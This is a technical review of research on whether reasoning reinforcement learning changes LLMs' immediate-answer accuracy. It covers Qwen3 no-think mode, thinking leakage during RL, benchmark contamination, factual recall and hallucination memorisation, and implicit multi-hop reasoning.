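Alibaba reports that Qwen3-32B in no-think mode scores 88.6% on MATH-500 and 31.0% on AIME24, compared with 83.6% and 18.9% for the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The token limit was 32,768 for MATH-500 and 38,912 for AIME, which left the model ample room to write out its working before answering. When He and colleagues forced Qwen3-32B to answer AIME problems right after an empty thinking block, it got none right.

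In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at the replies themselves. They compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, AIME24 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy, with mean output tokens in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, no-think | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.9% (703) | 82.9% (958) | 92.8% (4,384) |
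| AIME24 | 6.7% (1,729) | 24.0% (4,062) | 63.3% (11,395) |
| GPQA | 30.2% (775) | 47.9% (1,365) | 59.1% (7,451) |

On AIME24, the newer model wrote more than twice as much as the older one. Its no-think replies also contained words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which reasoning models often use when they check their work. Wang and colleagues counted 646 of them on MATH-500, 184 on AIME24 and 616 on GPQA, and none in the older model's replies. (The paper's text gives the figure of 646 for AIME24, but its tables assign it to MATH-500.)

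Counting these words detects only a small part of the reasoning. The counts are totals over all replies, and the accuracy figures suggest about ten replies to each of the 500 MATH problems, so such a word would appear roughly once in every eight replies. Wang and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge whether the visible replies contained reasoning. It found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the no-think replies from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, depending on the model and benchmark.

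Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues treat as a baseline that doesn't reason, probably writes out ordinary working without going back to reconsider it. A reply of 703 tokens is far longer than an answer to a MATH problem, and the example prompt in their paper asks for step-by-step reasoning. If the model does write out its working, then both models in the comparison do, and neither score measures immediate-answer accuracy.

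The size of the gap is uncertain too. In other tables of the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores about 75% on MATH-500 (close to Alibaba's own figure for MATH) and 13.3% on AIME24. With those scores, Qwen3-8B's lead shrinks from 23 points to about 8 on MATH-500 and from 17 to about 11 on AIME24.

### How merging the two modes changes no-think scores

No-think accuracy can change a great deal without any RL. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and ordinary solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. In one version they shuffled the two kinds of example together. In the other they trained on reasoning first and then on the mixture, which resembles the order Alibaba used for its flagship models. These are the no-think results on MATH-500, again with mean tokens in brackets:

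| Training examples | Mixed from the start | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.1% (2,214) | 47.3% (871) |
| 40,000 | 62.1% (1,438) | 43.5% (799) |
| 80,000 | 63.2% (1,086) | 51.9% (640) |
| 140,000 | 63.9% (776) | 63.6% (586) |

The model scored 75.0% with 609 tokens before this training. Every version in the table scored lower, even those that wrote much longer replies. At 140,000 examples, the reasoning-first model wrote about as much as the original but was 11 points less accurate. Learning to reason at length may have caused the drop, but so could imitating NuminaMath's solutions, which may be worse examples of how to reply than Alibaba's own data.

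At 40,000 examples, the two orders of training produced scores almost 19 points apart. If training order can change no-think accuracy this much, the fusion stage alone could account for a sizeable difference between a Qwen3 flagship and an older instruct model. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) also describes mode fusion as highly sensitive to the ratio of reasoning to ordinary examples. The model's developers average the weights of an instruct model and a reasoning model, then fine-tune the result on examples of both modes.

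### RL in no-think mode and the thinking leakage experiment

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* credits Ma and colleagues with showing in 2025 that a reasoning model remains surprisingly capable when its thinking block is empty. Starting from this result, the paper examines what RL improves when a hybrid model, which has both thinking and no-think modes, trains in no-think mode.

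The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, always with an empty thinking block. They tested the models on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two replies per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per reply. During training, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, its replies grew to 7,200 tokens, and its use of words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per reply. In thinking mode, the original model scored 0.74 and used over 100 such words per reply.

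The model's hidden states moved in the same direction. Let v be the difference between the original model's average hidden states in thinking mode and no-think mode on the same text, and let δ be the change that RL made in no-think mode. The study measures

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

where the dot is the inner product of two vectors. A value of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means movement as large as the whole difference between the modes. After training, α was 0.56 for the 8B model, 0.40 for 4B and 0.21 for 1.7B.

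All this could happen if RL taught the model new methods that merely resemble its thinking mode. The researchers tested this by intervening on the model.

**Scaling the weight change.** RL changes the weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW. The researchers multiplied ΔW by a factor c and tested the resulting model, W₀ + cΔW, in no-think mode without further training. Setting c = 1 gives the trained model.

| c | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Replies with a closing tag |
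|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 10,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 14,200 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 19,200 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 24,700 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 28,400 | 41% |

The last column concerns the tag that closes a thinking block. In no-think mode that block is already closed, and the original model never wrote the tag in 1,260 no-think replies. The scaled models did write it, typically 91% of the way through their replies. The tag appears at almost exactly the same point in thinking mode, so the scaled models were apparently finishing a thinking block they had not opened.

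Accuracy peaked at 0.72, just below the original thinking-mode score of 0.74, as expected if the RL update mostly switches thinking mode back on. The peak may be slightly too high because the factors were chosen on the same 90 problems.

**Exchanging activations.** The more direct test uses the trained 8B model at its normal strength. From the original model alone, the researchers found eight directions in each layer's hidden states that separate thinking mode from no-think mode. They then let the trained model write a reply while the original model read the same tokens. At every position, and in every layer but the last, they updated the trained model's hidden state h as follows:

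h ← h + QQᵀ(h₀ − h)

Here h₀ is the original model's hidden state, and QQᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the eight directions. The trained model therefore keeps all of RL's changes except those along these directions. The researchers also did the reverse, giving the original model the trained model's values along them.

In a new sample, the original model scored 0.189 and the trained one 0.411, a gain of 0.222. With the exchange, the trained model fell to 0.244, losing 75% of that gain. Its replies shrank from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens.

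| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain passed to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight with the most variation | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random ones | −3% | 10% |

Each score is based on 180 replies. If we treat these as independent, the drop from 0.411 to 0.244 is more than three standard errors. The difference from the most-variation control is about 2.4 standard errors, so the effect is probably specific to the directions that separate the modes. The 75% share is much less certain. The remaining gain of 0.055 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so some new skill is possible but not established.

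The study also traced how the empty block keeps the model in no-think mode. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the 8B model, only seven of 1,152 heads gave the empty block at least 10% of their attention. Hiding the block from the 5% of heads with the most attention on it shifted the original model most of the way to thinking mode (α = 0.78). Copying the output of one of these heads from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift that RL had caused. RL thus seems to weaken the signal that keeps the model from thinking.

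Steering the model without training can have a larger effect than the RL run. Adding the thinking direction to the original 8B model's hidden states raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.60 and lengthened replies from 2,800 to 15,800 tokens. The test used only one reply per problem, but the model evidently had the ability already.

GRPO moves the model toward thinking mode, even though the reward depends only on the final answer, because correct replies resembled thinking mode slightly more than wrong replies to the same questions did. A single update computed from such replies raised α by 0.0075, while the same update with the scores shuffled within each group lowered it by 0.0022.

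Other researchers have encountered the same difficulty. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) uses Qwen3 base models as students because a hybrid model in no-think mode might improve by silently reactivating its thinking. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reports that gains from training Qwen3-4B in no-think mode did not carry over consistently to thinking mode. Reactivation would explain this, since thinking is already active in that mode. The paper instead interprets the result as a reason to train and test in the same mode.

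### A strict retest

The trained 8B model works through problems in its visible reply, so its higher score is a gain in accuracy with written reasoning. Its immediate-answer accuracy could have gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

Forcing immediate answers from the original Qwen3-8B and the trained checkpoint would show whether leakage explains the whole gain in this run. If it does, the two models should score about the same. The answer limit should be a few tokens rather than 64, so that there is no room for arithmetic. The questions should be easier than AIME, ideally with the original model answering about 30% to 50% of them correctly without reasoning.

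Comparing the two generations takes more models. The best pair is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, because they have the same depth and Qwen3-32B had its own reasoning RL. To allow for the difference in pretraining, a tester should also force answers from both base models and compute

(Qwen3-32B − its base) − (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct − its base)

where each name stands for that model's immediate accuracy. Suppose the four scores are 40%, 34%, 33% and 29%. The newer model leads by 7 points, but its post-training added only 2 points more than the older model's did. Even this figure would combine RL with the supervised stages around it. Only Alibaba's checkpoints from just before and just after the reasoning RL stage could separate them.

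### Memorised test problems

A "before" score can also be too high because the model was trained on the test problems. The MATH problems had been public for about three years when Qwen2.5 came out, and its pretraining data included large amounts of mathematics from the web and other models.

Alibaba tried to remove test problems from Qwen2.5's training data. Its rule deletes a training text if the longest sequence of tokens that it shares, in order, with a test item has

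- at least 13 tokens, and
- at least 60% of the length of the shorter of the two.

For a 40-token problem in a longer text, the threshold is 24 tokens. A translation or a thorough rewording could fall below it and stay in the data. A test item of fewer than 13 tokens can never trigger the rule.

These gaps make memorisation possible but don't prove it happened. The leakage paper cites studies in which RL on a single example, or with random rewards, produced most of the usual gain on Qwen models. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so much of what RL brought out must have been in the models already. That could equally be memorised answers, a general skill or a formatting habit.

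Memorisation can make immediate answers appear to get worse when the underlying ability has improved. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the problems and recalls a fraction r of those answers, and its immediate accuracy on the rest is a. Its overall immediate accuracy is then

A = m × r + (1 − m) × a

With m = 10%, r = 100% and a = 25%, A is 32.5%. If RL raises a to 28% but halves r, A falls to 30.2%, even though the model has become better at problems it hasn't seen.

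Qwen3 may have memorised problems as well. AIME25 took place after the release of Qwen2.5, so Qwen2.5 can't have memorised it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 18.9% on AIME24 and 15.0% on AIME25, while Qwen3-32B in no-think mode scored 31.0% and 20.2%, so the newer model's lead shrank from 12 points to 5. With only 30 problems in each year, this may only reflect which problems came up, but it could also mean that Qwen3 had seen some of the AIME24 problems. A fair comparison of immediate answers needs problems newer than both models.

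## Questions answered from memory: single facts and multi-hop chains

Reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on some factual benchmarks and do worse on others. Almost all of these scores come from models that reasoned before answering, so they don't show what reasoning RL did to immediate recall. The evidence on immediate recall is indirect. Instruct models recall much less in an immediate answer than they have stored, which leaves room for RL to improve immediate recall. But RL on factual questions can reinforce false statements that a model made in its reasoning.

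Recalling a single fact does not require a long sequence of dependent steps, so the depth of a forward pass matters much less than it does in mathematics. Questions that chain several facts are harder because the model needs the result of one lookup before it can start the next.

### SimpleQA and TriviaQA

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two benchmarks. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and TriviaQA has 17,944 easier ones. The models had to answer from memory, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers.

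The reasoning models had their reasoning on. The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after training on reasoning.

| Training | Before | After | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, no-think | Qwen3-32B, thinking | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
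| | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
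| | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

In the paper's full results, all four models that had supervised training followed by RL did better on both benchmarks, although the opening chart presents DeepSeek-R1 as the exception to a general decline. R1's gain of 4.7 points on SimpleQA is about five standard errors, while the larger GLM model's gain of 0.6 points is only about one.

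These gains don't establish that RL improved recall. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's TriviaQA score by 4.0 points without changing the model's weights. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 separately from the same base model, and R1 scored 2.2 points higher than V3, a smaller gain than Qwen3-32B's. Reasoning before answering could therefore account for R1's whole lead, even if its immediate recall didn't improve.

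The three RL-only models make better matched pairs, because RL started from the "before" model in each case. Their TriviaQA accuracy fell by 6 to 30 points. But Yao, Liu and colleagues describe two ways such models fail, and both involve the written reasoning. A model may repeat one flawed idea in different words, or it may give a final answer that doesn't match its reasoning. In either case, it might have been right if it had answered immediately.

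A loss of stored facts could still explain part of the fall in accuracy. The researchers looked at how much each kind of training had changed the weights and concluded that forgetting alone doesn't explain the errors. A more direct check would be to force immediate answers from MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero on the same TriviaQA questions. If the 30-point gap disappeared, the written reasoning would be the cause.

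The average of the two scores also fell in all five distilled pairs, so a decline on factual questions is not by itself evidence that RL did harm.

### Three hallucination benchmarks

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports the opposite order for V3 and R1, with R1 hallucinating more. The study compared six pairs of models, including these two, on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval, and found markedly higher hallucination rates after large-scale RL or training on long reasoning. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled, and the other two were R1 and QwQ-32B.

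TruthfulQA and HaluEval measure something different from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so a model can fail by repeating a common error even if it has stored the correct fact. On HaluEval, the model sees a question with two candidate answers and has to judge which is correct. R1 could be better than V3 at recalling obscure facts but worse at these tasks.

R1 evidently reasoned before answering in Li and Ng's study too. They took 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and looked for the cause of each error by hand. Most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. An immediate answer has no such steps, so R1 might have answered some of these questions correctly without reasoning. The sample contains no questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so we can't tell from it how often reasoning helped.

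Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation. RL has nothing to reinforce when a model always gets a question wrong, which is part of their explanation and a point Kim and colleagues made about hard mathematics problems. This explains why RL may leave a misremembered fact uncorrected, but not why a model would start to get a fact wrong that it used to get right.

### How much stored knowledge an immediate answer misses

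In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model knows but fails to recall. They gave eight pairs of instruct and reasoning models three kinds of prompt: a direct prompt for the final answer only, a second prompt for the answer and an explanation, and a structured prompt with instructions to recall related facts or categories first and then work toward the answer.

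One of their benchmarks, MedConceptsQA, tests whether models know what medical codes stand for. For example, ICD-9-CM code 57.95 means "Replacement of indwelling urinary catheter". A model that can't recall this directly may still recall which chapter covers the code, then which range of procedures it falls in, and finally the procedure itself.

The table shows accuracy on MedConceptsQA in percent, based on the most common answer from three runs. The Kimi models come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

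| | Instruct, direct | Instruct, structured | Reasoning, direct | Reasoning, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.8 | 48.9 | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.2 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.5 | 75.0 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
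| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 91.1 |

R1 leads V3 by 23.7 points with the direct prompt and by 7.5 with the structured prompt. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, R1 leads by 8.3 points with the direct prompt, but both models score 56.9% with the structured prompt.

An instruct model that follows the direct prompt answers immediately, but a reasoning model can follow it and still reason in its thinking block first. The reasoning models evidently did this. They had up to 10,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as working through the code hierarchy without being told to. The first column is therefore close to immediate accuracy, while the third is accuracy with reasoning.

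DeepSeek-V3.1 is a hybrid model, so its two rows of results apparently come from the same weights. Yet its gap under the direct prompt is 26.8 points, the largest of the eight. A gap this large can therefore arise without any difference in training, so the gap between V3 and R1 is not evidence that RL changed immediate recall.

The instruct scores are more informative. V3 answered 54.1% of the questions correctly with the direct prompt and 71.7% with the structured one. Kimi-K2.5 got 29% of the questions wrong in all three runs with the direct prompt and 6% with the structured one. These models had the facts, or enough related facts to work out the answer, but failed to use them in an immediate answer. RL could therefore substantially improve immediate recall without adding knowledge.

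Zhang and colleagues also compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B models at the last token of a question, before any written reasoning, with the states for a plain statement of the same fact. Across 100 medical codes, the instruct and reasoning models' states stayed close to the base model's, but shifted more for questions than for statements. The instruct model's average similarity to the base model was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements, where 1 means the same direction. The distilled model's states shifted much further, with similarities of 0.808 and 0.892.

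This suggests that training mostly changed how the models process a question, not the facts they store. An immediate answer depends on that processing, so RL may well affect it. But we can't tell from a similarity score whether the change makes the right answer more likely. The score also comes from comparing released models that differ in all of their post-training, not only in RL.

### RL on facts the model has not seen

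To isolate the effect of RL, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one set of PopQA facts and tested it on another. They used Dolma, a large collection of web text, to estimate how often a model would have seen each fact.

1. For training, they chose questions whose subject and answer never appeared close together in Dolma, and which the model got wrong three times out of three. This left 731 questions.
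2. For testing, they chose questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times, and which the model also got wrong three times out of three. This left 208.
3. They made sure that the two sets asked about different relations. If one set asked about people's occupations, the other did not.
4. They trained the model with GRPO on the first set and then tested it on the second.

RL raised accuracy on the test set from 0% to 10.1% (21 of 208 questions, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%). Supervised fine-tuning on the same 731 questions raised it to only 0.96%. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 7.05% with RL and 0.64% with fine-tuning.

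A model that misses a question three times will sometimes get it right on a fourth try by luck. The fine-tuned models had the same chance to do so and gained less than one point, so luck probably explains little of the gain from RL. The models also can't have learned the answers from the training questions, because those covered different relations.

The researchers then varied the training method.

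| Training on the 731 questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, collected once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new responses collected for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO with responses collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with new responses once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO with new responses for every update | 10.1% |

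Most of the gain comes from training on fresh responses. Once the responses are fresh, penalizing wrong ones, which only GRPO does, adds almost nothing. The same may be true in mathematics, which would help explain the eleven-point gap that Kim and colleagues found between fine-tuning and RL.

It is unclear whether Qwen3-8B could write out reasoning in this test, so the ten-point gain may not be a gain in immediate recall. Training also rewarded any response that contained an acceptable answer, so a model could increase its reward by naming several candidates. If the test used the same check, some of the 21 correct answers could come from lists of guesses. Forcing the model to answer within a few tokens would rule out both explanations.

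### False statements learned from the model's own reasoning

Reasoning RL rewards a whole response when its final answer is right, including any false statements made along the way. In mathematics, a wrong step that the model later corrects does little harm. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tests what happens with factual questions.

A question whose answer is Mount Everest illustrates the problem. The model's reasoning contains a statement that the mountain is in Arizona, then a retraction, then the right answer. Because the answer is right, the reward also reinforces the false statement about Arizona.

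Atmakuru and Goyal used GRPO to train six open models, five from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and an older one called OLMoE, on 3,609 questions from each of two sources. One source was TriviaQA, and the other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles that the models first read in an extra round of pretraining. GPT-4.1-mini then picked a false statement from a correct response to each question and turned it into a multiple-choice question with that statement as the "right" option.

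The researchers put this question to the model at nine checkpoints and calculated

memorisation score = average recall after the update − recall just before it

where recall is 1 if the model picks the false option and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model writes a false statement between the third and fourth of the eight checkpoints saved during RL. It doesn't pick the statement at the third checkpoint but does so at three of the remaining five. The score is then 3/5 − 0 = 0.6.

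Averaged over all models and both sources, recall of the false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points. As a control, the researchers collected false statements from responses to 1,000 questions that the models never trained on, and recall of those rose by only 0.17 points. The effect appeared in every model:

| | QuALITY, trained | QuALITY, control | TriviaQA, trained | TriviaQA, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
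| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. TriviaQA scores differed by at most 0.18 points between statements the model had retracted and those it had not. A second pass through the training data didn't erase the effect, and a penalty for moving far from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point. PPO produced scores similar to GRPO's.

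Harder questions produced stronger memorisation, which Atmakuru and Goyal link to the way GRPO scores responses. A correct response scores about 2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but about 0.38 if seven are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces a false statement in the only correct response to a hard question seven times as strongly as one in a correct response to a question with seven correct responses.

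Most of the multiple-choice questions didn't offer the true statement, so a model that chose the false one more often hadn't necessarily forgotten the truth. The researchers checked a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions by hand and found 39 that happened to include the true statement. On those 39, the model chose the true statement 27 times before one pass of training and 15 times after, while its choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but the fall in correct choices is nearly three standard errors.

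The models' overall accuracy still rose over two passes, by an average of 3.2 points on new TriviaQA questions and 8.9 on QuALITY. False statements in responses with a wrong final answer generally became no more likely, and on TriviaQA they became somewhat less likely. So RL strengthened some errors and weakened others, with a net improvement on the test questions.

The evaluation prompts in this study instruct the model to think before it answers, so the memorisation scores and accuracy figures both seem to include written reasoning. The closest thing to a test without reasoning is a separate check of the probability that the model assigns to each false statement directly after the question. This probability rose sharply after the update for statements from training, with no comparable rise for the control. A false statement can therefore become more likely even as a first response, but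 the check doesn't measure the accuracy of immediate answers.

The result also applies mainly to RL on factual questions. A model trained only on mathematics writes few sentences about geography or history, so the reward has few of them to strengthen. But developers also include other material in training, and Atmakuru and Goyal found at least one false claim in 27% to 55% of the sentences in correct responses.

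Li and Ng propose a method that could reduce the problem, in which a second model checks each sentence of the reasoning against reference texts. Training then lowers the probability of sentences that contradict those texts, even if the final answer is right. They report fewer hallucinations in Qwen2.5 and Llama models trained this way. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalizing every false statement might also make a model less likely to try out ideas and reject them, which is part of why reasoning works.

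### How a two-hop test works

"In which city was the author of *Lolita* born?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the book to its author, Vladimir Nabokov, and the second from Nabokov to Saint Petersburg. Nabokov is the bridge entity, which is needed to answer the question but isn't mentioned in it. A model that reasons in writing can write "Nabokov" and then recall his birthplace. A model that answers immediately has to recall the author in its earlier layers and the birthplace in later ones, before it writes the first word of the answer.

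A correct answer doesn't prove that the model did this. It could have got there by several shortcuts:

- Biographies of Nabokov mention both *Lolita* and Saint Petersburg. A model that has read many of them may connect the title with the city directly.
- The question may give the answer away. "In which country was the composer of *Finlandia* born?" needs no knowledge of Sibelius.
- Some answers are common. If a third of the authors in a test were born in London, a model that always answers "London" gets a third of the questions right.

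RL could make any of these shortcuts more or less frequent, which would change the two-hop score even if the model's ability to combine facts stayed the same.

Before the test, testers can remove many of the two-hop questions that a model might answer without using both hops. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the subject and answer of a single-fact question appear within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma. Testers could use the same count to find two-hop questions whose first and last entities often occur together. They can also delete the first hop and ask only "In which city was the author born?" If the model still gives the right answer, it may be guessing from the form of the question.

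*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using invented facts. The questions are about made-up people linked by relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data include each individual fact, and the test questions combine these facts in ways that no training question did.

### Why the score depends on knowing both facts

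A model that hasn't learned who wrote *Lolita* will fail a two-hop question that needs that fact, however good it is at combining facts. The raw two-hop score therefore depends on both the facts a model has learned and its ability to combine them. To separate the two, testers also ask about each fact on its own, then count only the two-hop questions for which the model answers both single-fact questions correctly.

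Take a test of 1,000 two-hop questions on which a model gets 150 right both before and after RL. Before RL, it knew both facts for 600 of the questions. After RL, it knows both for only 500. If all the correct answers come from questions whose facts it knows, then

- before RL: 150 / 600 = 25%
- after RL: 150 / 500 = 30%

The unchanged score of 15% hides two opposite changes. The model has lost some facts and become better at combining those it still has.

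Shortcuts can spoil this calculation. Let K be the share of questions for which the model knows both facts, q its accuracy on those and g its accuracy on the rest. The raw score is

A = K × q + (1 − K) × g

In the example above, g is zero. Suppose instead that 30 of the 150 correct answers before RL, and 50 of the 150 after it, came from questions with a missing fact. Then q is 120/600 before and 100/500 after, which is 20% both times, so q no longer improves. Testers should report g as well as q, because a high g is a sign of shortcuts or guessing.

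The 500 questions may also be easier than the 600. If RL damaged mainly the model's memory of obscure facts, the remaining questions are about well-known people and books, whose facts the model may combine more easily. A fairer comparison uses only the questions whose facts the model knows at both checkpoints. It also needs enough questions, because with the numbers above, the five-point rise is just under two standard errors.

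The single-fact questions also need immediate answers. V3 answered 43.0% of PopQA questions correctly with the direct prompt and 56.9% with the structured one. If testers let the model reason on the single-fact questions, they would count as known many facts that it can't recall immediately. The model would then seem worse at combining facts than it is. The error would probably be larger after RL, because a reasoning model reasons by default.

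### How much training data implicit chains need

Yao, Du and colleagues measured what a small model needs to learn such chains without writing out intermediate steps. They trained transformers of the smallest GPT-2 size from scratch on data about 500 invented people and 20 relations. The data included a profile of each person with all their facts, as well as questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" followed only by the answer. The model had to give the right name as its next token.

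The table shows the smallest amount of training data they tried that took accuracy on new questions above 80%.

| | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| Three hops | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| Four hops | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

The three-hop task needed ten times as many training questions as the two-hop task, and the four-hop task a hundred times as many. In a smaller version with 250 people and 10 relations, they needed 5 and 20 times as many. Models trained on too little data failed almost completely. With 100,000 three-hop training questions, half the number needed, accuracy was 4.9%.

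The number of possible combinations of relations seems to be the main cause. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two hops, a model learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions. Starting with two-hop questions and adding longer ones in stages also cut the number of four-hop questions needed from 2,000,000 to 100,000, not counting the shorter questions. Mixing all lengths from the start helped much less.

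The trained four-hop model performed the lookups one after another. Yao, Du and colleagues replaced the hidden state in one layer with the state from a question that had a different person at one hop. Changing the person at the first hop had the strongest effect in the first layer, changing the person at the second hop mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later hops depended on later layers.

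They also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L has to grow with the number of hops k. If the model's attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about,

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits per value, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads in each layer. The bound is very weak in practice. With 16-bit values and the smallest GPT-2's width of 768 and 12 heads, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy it for any chain of up to 1.2 million hops. It doesn't prevent any current model from answering two-hop or three-hop questions immediately.

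The training requirement is a more serious obstacle, and reasoning RL does little to meet it directly. Yao, Du and colleagues' models were trained on questions followed immediately by their answers. In reasoning RL, the model writes out the bridge entity, so the second lookup starts from a name already in the text. The reward does not specifically encourage doing both lookups in one pass. RL could still help indirectly, for example by making each lookup more reliable. Their experiments used no RL, though, and the largest models had 770 million parameters, so the exact factors may not hold for much larger models trained on ordinary text.

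### Chained lookups in V3 and R1

Zhang and colleagues compared V3 with R1 on a task with an adjustable number of lookups, but both models wrote out the path through the category hierarchy. Each question names two patent codes and asks for the closest category that contains both. The depth is the total number of steps from the two codes up to that category. In an easier version with everyday categories, softball leagues and mixed martial arts leagues are each one step below sports leagues, so the depth is two.

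The researchers scored the paths from 0 to 1 for naming the right categories in the right order. At depth two, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. From depth four onwards R1 scored higher, and at depth six it led by 0.107. These differences are uncertain because there were only 20 questions at each depth. If they are real, R1 is better at long chains of written lookups and worse at the short ones, which most resemble an immediate answer.

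None of these comparisons of reasoning models reports immediate-answer accuracy on two-hop or three-hop questions both before and after RL. The released checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think would suit such a test. At each checkpoint, the model would have to answer every two-hop question, and the two single-fact questions it combines, without reasoning first. Detecting a rise in two-hop accuracy from 25% to 30% at two standard errors would require about 640 questions for which the model knows both facts. If the model has an independent 80% chance of knowing each fact, the test would need about 1,000 two-hop questions in total. A three-hop test would need about 1,250, because the model would know all three facts for only 51% of the questions.

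## Commercial models at their lowest reasoning setting

At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 performs about as well as GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that doesn't reason before it replies. This is only weak evidence that reasoning RL leaves the accuracy of immediate answers roughly unchanged, because both models could write out working in their visible replies and OpenAI has not disclosed how the two are related. A much stricter test by Redwood Research, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, measured the effect of the prompt rather than the effect of training.

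### What "minimal" and "none" do

GPT-5 can still use a few hidden reasoning tokens at "minimal", its lowest setting. Later models have a "none" setting that prevents them from using any. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), developers can therefore prompt GPT-5.1 at "none" much as they would GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o.

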